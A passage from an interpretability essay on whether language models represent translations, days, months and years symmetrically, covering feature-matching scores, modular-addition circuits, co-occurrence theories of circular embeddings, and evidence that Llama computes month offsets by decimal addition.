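$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \lVert \tilde a(c,\mathrm{French}) - P\,\tilde a(c,\mathrm{English})\rVert^2}{\sum_c \lVert \tilde a(c,\mathrm{French})\rVert^2}.$$

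A perfect match scores 1, and predicting the French average every time scores 0. Suppose an "animal" and a "tool" feature in English give (2, 0) for a cat and (0, 2) for a hammer, while their French counterparts give (1.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.8). Subtracting each feature's average leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for English, and (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.8) for French. The squared error is 0.16 and the total to explain is 2.56, so $R$ is 0.94. Researchers should report this score separately for shared features and for features with a counterpart, because many shared features could otherwise hide the absence of families.

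As a control, pairing each English sentence with the translation of a different sentence should bring the score to zero or below. Running the analysis on a network with random weights measures how much of the match comes from the tokens themselves. Repeating it with dictionaries of different sizes, and on the neurons directly, tests whether the families are artifacts of the method. Following the three separately fitted matches from English to French to Chinese and back to English should return each feature to itself.

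For matched features, researchers can compare the weight of each connection with that of its counterpart in the other languages, using randomly paired features from the same layers as a baseline. They should also activate corresponding features by the same amount and check whether the probabilities of the corresponding words rise equally.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only shared features predict unseen words | Invariance, with separate language detectors |
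| Matched language-specific features predict unseen words, and the matches combine | Equivariant feature families |
| The same, but the weights differ | Equivariant features in an asymmetric circuit |
| Matches work only for the words used to find them | No evidence of a general rule |

Harrasse and colleagues have released their models and transcoders, which would allow a first version in small models with French, German or Chinese alongside English. Their models could also be used to test whether symmetry in the data produces symmetry in the network. If it does, the score and the agreement between weights should be higher in the model trained on equal amounts of all five languages than in the one whose training data is 90% English.

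## Testing whether language models represent cycles and sequences symmetrically

Days of the week avoid most of the difficulties of translation. Replacing each day in a sentence with the next is an exact operation, and doing it seven times restores the original sentence, so the replacements form the group $Z_7$. Shifting months gives $Z_{12}$ in the same way. We can also shift years and other sequences, but only until we reach an end.

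### Networks trained only on addition

The clearest results come from small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. With twelve numbers on the clock, 8 + 6 gives 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. Its architecture treated the numbers as unrelated symbols, yet training had produced features that describe each number $a$ by pairs of the form

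$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right),$$

where $p$ is how many numbers there are and $k$ is a whole number, the frequency. Adding 1 to $a$ rotates the pair by $360k/p$ degrees, so the features follow a linear action without being copies of one another.

This layout makes addition easy. Since $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, and a similar identity holds for the sine, multiplying the features of two numbers gives the features of their sum. On the clock with twelve numbers and $k = 1$, 8 lies at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. No separate step has to subtract 12. The network can then score each candidate answer $c$ by

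$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p},$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct. Increasing $a$ by 1 moves every score to the next candidate, so the output is equivariant as well. One frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. With $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.998, but adding up the scores from several frequencies widens the gap.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that small networks learn other groups in a similar way, by assigning a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained to combine permutations and gave a different explanation, based on the smaller groups contained in the full group. The outputs can't show which explanation is right, because any network that answers correctly is equivariant at its output.

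### Circles for days and months

Language models learn about days and months from ordinary text, so there is less reason to expect a clean circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for one using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They used 49 prompts about days and 144 about months, covering every starting point and every interval up to a full cycle. At many layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the activations for the starting day or month formed a circle in the two directions along which they varied most.

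Engels and colleagues argue that the models use these circles to answer the questions. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, agree that interventions on such geometry can systematically change what a model does. But two other results from Engels and colleagues show that a model can have circular representations and still fail to calculate. GPT-2 has them too, but its accuracy on both sets of questions was trivial. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did badly when the same problems were written as plain modular addition.

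Researchers have since described similar structures for many other concepts. In 2025, Modell and colleagues formalised the idea, relating distances in activation space to relations within the concept. To test for equivariance, we need to know more specifically whether a single operation on the activations maps the representation of each day of the week to that of the next.

### From inner products to a rotation

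A plot of two directions out of several thousand can't answer that, but the Gram matrix can. Suppose a model gives the seven days the vectors $w_0, \ldots, w_6$, and the inner product of any two depends only on the interval between the days. The Gram matrix $G$ is then circulant, so $G_{i+1,\,j+1} = G_{ij}$, with index 7 counting as 0. Let $U$ be the linear map that sends each $w_i$ to $w_{i+1}$. For any coefficients $c_i$,

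$$\Big\lVert \sum_i c_i w_{i+1} \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, G_{i+1,\,j+1} = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, G_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_i c_i w_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

So $U$ preserves the length of every combination of the vectors. It must send any combination that adds up to zero to zero, so it is well defined even if the seven vectors are not independent. Because $U$ is linear and preserves lengths, it is a rotation or a reflection of the space the vectors span. Replacing each day with the next therefore has the same effect on the vectors as applying $U$, as equivariance requires.

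For days, $U$ must be a rotation. Seven applications of $U$ restore every vector, but a map that reverses orientation would still reverse it after seven applications, because seven is odd. For months, $U$ can include a reflection, for instance if the component along some direction is positive for odd months and negative for even ones.

Real models satisfy the condition only approximately. If a single rotation in a plane mapped each day to the next, neighbouring days would be 51.4 degrees apart. Gupta and colleagues measured angles between 44.3 and 59.8 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, so rotating a day by 51.4 degrees can miss the next day by up to about 8 degrees.

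The condition can also hold for words with no cyclic order. A model could represent seven unrelated words with vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other. Their Gram matrix has the same number along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is circulant in whatever order we list the words. Evidence for a cycle has to come from the off-diagonal entries, which should be larger for neighbouring days than for distant ones and should lose this pattern when we shuffle the days.

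### Why text arranges the months in a circle

Months have this pattern in text before any network sees it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circles by how often words occur near each other. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences. If $P_i$ is the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding $i$ and $j$ together, the vectors approximately encode the matrix

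$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry of $M$ is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they appear together twice as often. If the vectors have enough dimensions and $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, their Gram matrix equals $M$.

Now suppose that the co-occurrence of two months, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. The part of $M$ that covers the months is then circulant, and so is their Gram matrix. Since waves are the eigenvectors of a circulant matrix, each month's vector consists of waves evaluated at its position in the year. With positions $x_i$ running from −1 to 1, the vector is, up to a common scale,

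$$\big[a_1\cos(k_1x_i),\ a_1\sin(k_1x_i),\ a_2\cos(k_2x_i),\ a_2\sin(k_2x_i),\ \ldots\big], \quad k_n = \pi n.$$

The subscript $n$ is the number of cycles per year. Moving one month ahead rotates the first pair by 30 degrees, the second by 60 and the third by 90.

The amplitudes $a_n$ depend on how quickly the association between months fades as they get further apart. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits well. For many evenly spaced words it gives

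$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{1 + s^2k_n^2}},$$

where $s$ is the interval over which the association falls by a factor of about 2.7. Because the year has length 2 in these units, $s = 1$ means six months. The first three amplitudes are then

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\pi^2}} \approx 0.43, \quad a_2 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+4\pi^2}} \approx 0.22, \quad a_3 \approx 0.15.$$

With only twelve words, the limit is slightly off. Summing the same decay over twelve months gives 0.43, 0.23 and 0.17, and the first pair accounts for about 60% of the variance, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle. In three dimensions the circle bends into a saddle, because the third direction belongs to the wave that repeats twice a year.

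To test this, Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The counts for months depended mainly on the interval between them. The exponential curve did not fit the diagonal entries, which describe how often a month occurs near itself, but changing them all by the same amount doesn't alter the eigenvectors. The predicted circles and Gram matrices closely resembled those from embeddings trained on Wikipedia and from inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. The theory usually got the overall scale of the amplitudes wrong, because the real matrix has many negative eigenvalues, but it predicted their relative sizes well.

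The vector for "May" falls off the circle of months because the word is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when finding the main directions in the word embeddings. In Gemma, "May" was also out of place when the prompt was only the name of the month. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over the layers. A language model can therefore restore a symmetry that its input vectors lack, which a theory based on counts of word pairs can't explain.

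### Years, states and other uneven sets

Shifting years does not give a group action, but much of the argument still applies. If the inner product of two years' vectors depends only on the interval between the years, the map from each year to the next still preserves lengths, and a single rotation or reflection can map every year except the last to the next. Karkada and colleagues show that the main directions are again waves, but these no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the range. With $s = 1$, their formula gives about 0.65 cycles for the slowest wave and 1.05 for the next.

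The theory also predicts that a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to the activations, can recover the year from the vector. Each additional wave makes the estimate more precise. A successful probe shows that a model stores dates in order, but a probe could also succeed if the years were unevenly spaced, so its success is weaker evidence of symmetry than the full set of inner products.

The Wikipedia embeddings for years had kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrences don't depend only on the interval between years, so the symmetry breaks there, as expected.

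The 48 contiguous US states are even less regular, because they are unevenly spaced. Karkada and colleagues built a model in which the association between two states depends only on the distance between them, and chose its two parameters by eye. The model predicted waves that vary slowly across the map, which resembled the main directions in word embeddings and, more loosely, in Gemma. The match with Gemma required leaving out Gemma's leading direction, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

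### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

To test whether the circle depends only on how months occur with one another, Karkada and colleagues set all 144 month-by-month entries of $M$ to zero, the value for unrelated words. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table of counts, not the sentences. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the correct order, again with May left out. Their inner products also came close to the original values of the erased entries.

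The explanation they propose is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences many words at once. Here it is the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to order the months. If $t_i$ is the time of year at which word $i$ peaks, they write its probability at time $t$ as

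$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is a seasonal curve that averages to zero. Suppose every word becomes 50% more common at its peak and 50% less common half a year later, following a cosine. Averaging over the year, two words that peak one month apart occur together 10.8% more often than chance, and two that peak six months apart 12.5% less often. The association depends only on the difference between their peaks, even though nobody assumed a symmetry between pairs of words. The symmetry comes from giving all the words the same curve $g$ and spreading their peaks evenly over the year.

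This also explains why the circle is so hard to remove. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 of 625 million entries. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. When the researchers instead used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" as a non-seasonal control, the months came out in the wrong order. The control's failure to restore the order makes this better evidence than another close match between a predicted circle and an observed one.

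### From symmetric predictions to symmetric weights

Word embeddings have no layers, and language models do not learn by counting pairs of words. Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, start instead from next-word prediction. They replace everything below the last layer with free variables. The matrix $W$ has one row for each candidate word, $H$ has one column for each context, and their product contains the scores, or logits, that softmax turns into probabilities. If $Y$ contains the correct probabilities, the simplified model solves

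$$\min_{W,H}\ \sum_j \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{softmax}((WH)_{:,j}),\ Y_{:,j}\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert W\rVert^2 \le E_W,\ \lVert H\rVert^2 \le E_H,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $j$ runs over the contexts, and $E_W$ and $E_H$ limit the sizes of the matrices.

Suppose a project that starts on Monday finishes on Tuesday in 50% of texts, on Wednesday in 30% and on Thursday in 20%. If projects that start on Tuesday have the same probabilities one day later, and so on through the week, $Y$ is circulant. Du and colleagues prove that the logits of every best solution are then circulant too, as are the Gram matrices of the words and of the contexts. A rotation therefore maps each day's output vector to the next day's, by the argument about inner products.

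The proof takes any solution, shifts the logits for each starting day to line up with Monday's, and averages them. Because the loss is convex, the averaged logits have an overall loss no higher than that of the original logits, and they never require larger matrices. A solution that isn't circulant would therefore leave some of the allowed matrix size unused. Du and colleagues assume that the best solution uses all of it, so the best solution must be circulant.

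A related theorem covers interchangeable words, such as "red", "green" and "blue" in answers about people's favourite colours. If every reordering of the words' probabilities is equally common among the contexts, the words' vectors have equal lengths and are equally far apart. The cosine between any two of $m$ such vectors is $-1/(m-1)$, which is −0.5 for three words and −0.25 for five. The result also holds for a smaller group of reorderings, as long as the group can move any ordered pair of words to any other.

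Both theorems assume that the data are exactly symmetric and that there are at least as many dimensions as words. The second assumption easily holds for the seven days of the week, but not for a whole vocabulary. Du and colleagues do not determine how much the solution changes when the data are only nearly symmetric, as real text is.

They tested the predictions on GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and RWKV7-7.2B. For the days of the week, they subtracted the average vector, found the circulant matrix closest to the Gram matrix, and reported the difference between the two relative to the size of the Gram matrix. For five kitchen utensils, they measured the difference from equally spaced vectors in the same way. They conclude that the models naturally show the predicted geometry.

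A small difference is weaker evidence of a weekly cycle than it seems. Suppose that, after subtracting their average, the vectors for the seven days have length 1 and cosines of −0.10, −0.17 and −0.23 at intervals of one, two and three days. The difference is zero in calendar order, but no shuffling of the days could raise it above 12%, because the diagonal entries of the matrix are much larger than the others. Seven unrelated words with vectors at right angles would also have a difference of zero. To show that the models have learned the order of the days, researchers should compare calendar order with shuffled orders, and the days with unrelated words of similar frequency.

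The test with colours has a similar weakness. The prompts had the form "Among three primary colors, orange is a mix of red and", and the theory predicts that prompts with the same answer should have similar vectors. The results agree with this prediction. But we would expect any model that answers correctly to group prompts by their answers, with or without an underlying symmetry.

The choice of words matters for both theories. Researchers picked days, months and utensils because they looked symmetric, and there is no estimate of how common such sets are in the vocabulary. The distortions at "May" and the world wars show that the vectors follow the statistics of the text even where these depart from the ideal cycle.

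### Seven positions or a continuous week

The symmetry group of the weekday circle could be larger than $Z_7$. Gupta and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early time of day moves a weekday's representation towards the previous day, while mentioning a late time moves it towards the next. If the circle represented time continuously, a rotation by half the angle between adjacent days would correspond to twelve hours.

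Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. They found the same shifts, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, far less than half the distance between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represented clock time mainly along another direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the circle.

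They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for "Wednesday" along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour, but moving it the same distance along the other component of the difference between late and early times changed the prediction by one to two hours.

The circle also had seven stable places, one near each day. When the researchers moved an early layer's activations around the circle at constant speed, the model's predictions changed little near each day and quickly in between. The predictions changed more smoothly when the activations were moved at a late layer, so an experiment at one layer can be misleading about the whole network. In ordinary web text, activations clustered at the seven positions, with none on the arcs between them. The evidence supports an approximate symmetry under whole-day steps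 but not under rotations by arbitrary angles.

### Whether the model calculates with the circle

A language model that lays out words symmetrically may not compute with them symmetrically. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. With months on a circle, the more obvious method would be to rotate by half a turn, as the small networks do.

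They located the addition by copying selected directions of the activations from one prompt into another. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem made it output 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but copying from them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. In this middle layer, the circle was also missing from the position where the model prepares its answer, and it appeared there only several layers later.

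The addition does use rotating pairs, but their periods are those of decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. Adding 1 to the sum turns the period-10 pair by 36 degrees. The table shows what happens to these pairs when the starting month moves ahead by one in a question about six months later, with a period-12 pair for comparison:

| Starting month | Sum | Period 2 | Period 10 | Period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
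| July → August | 13 → 14 | 180° | 36° | 30° |
| December → January | 18 → 7 | 180° | −36° | 30° |

The period-10 pair turns in the opposite direction when moving from December to January, so no single rotation describes moving to the next month. A period-12 pair would turn by the same angle at every step, including that one. This part of the model is approximately equivariant to adding 1 to a number, but not to the cycle of months.

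The model's mistakes fit this explanation. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it answered 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most errors were on questions that went past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. If the computation were exactly equivariant, the starting month would make no difference to accuracy. When the model got a question about months wrong, copying the activations into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the failure often came in converting the sum to a month.

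Interventions on individual neurons support the same mechanism. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in one layer that write to the rotating pairs. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of that type in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Turning the pairs also steered the model, but only when the researchers made the pairs ten times larger than normal, which suggests that other features also influence the answer.

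These results do not necessarily contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues. Changing a day's position on the circle could change the answer even if later layers use the circle only to identify the day in the question, and the addition happens elsewhere in a different format.

Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions about moving forward in time, so other models may calculate directly on the circle. They also didn't trace how the model converts 14 to February. The cycle of months has to enter the calculation at that step, which could be anything from a general rule for subtracting 12 to a separately memorised month for each sum.
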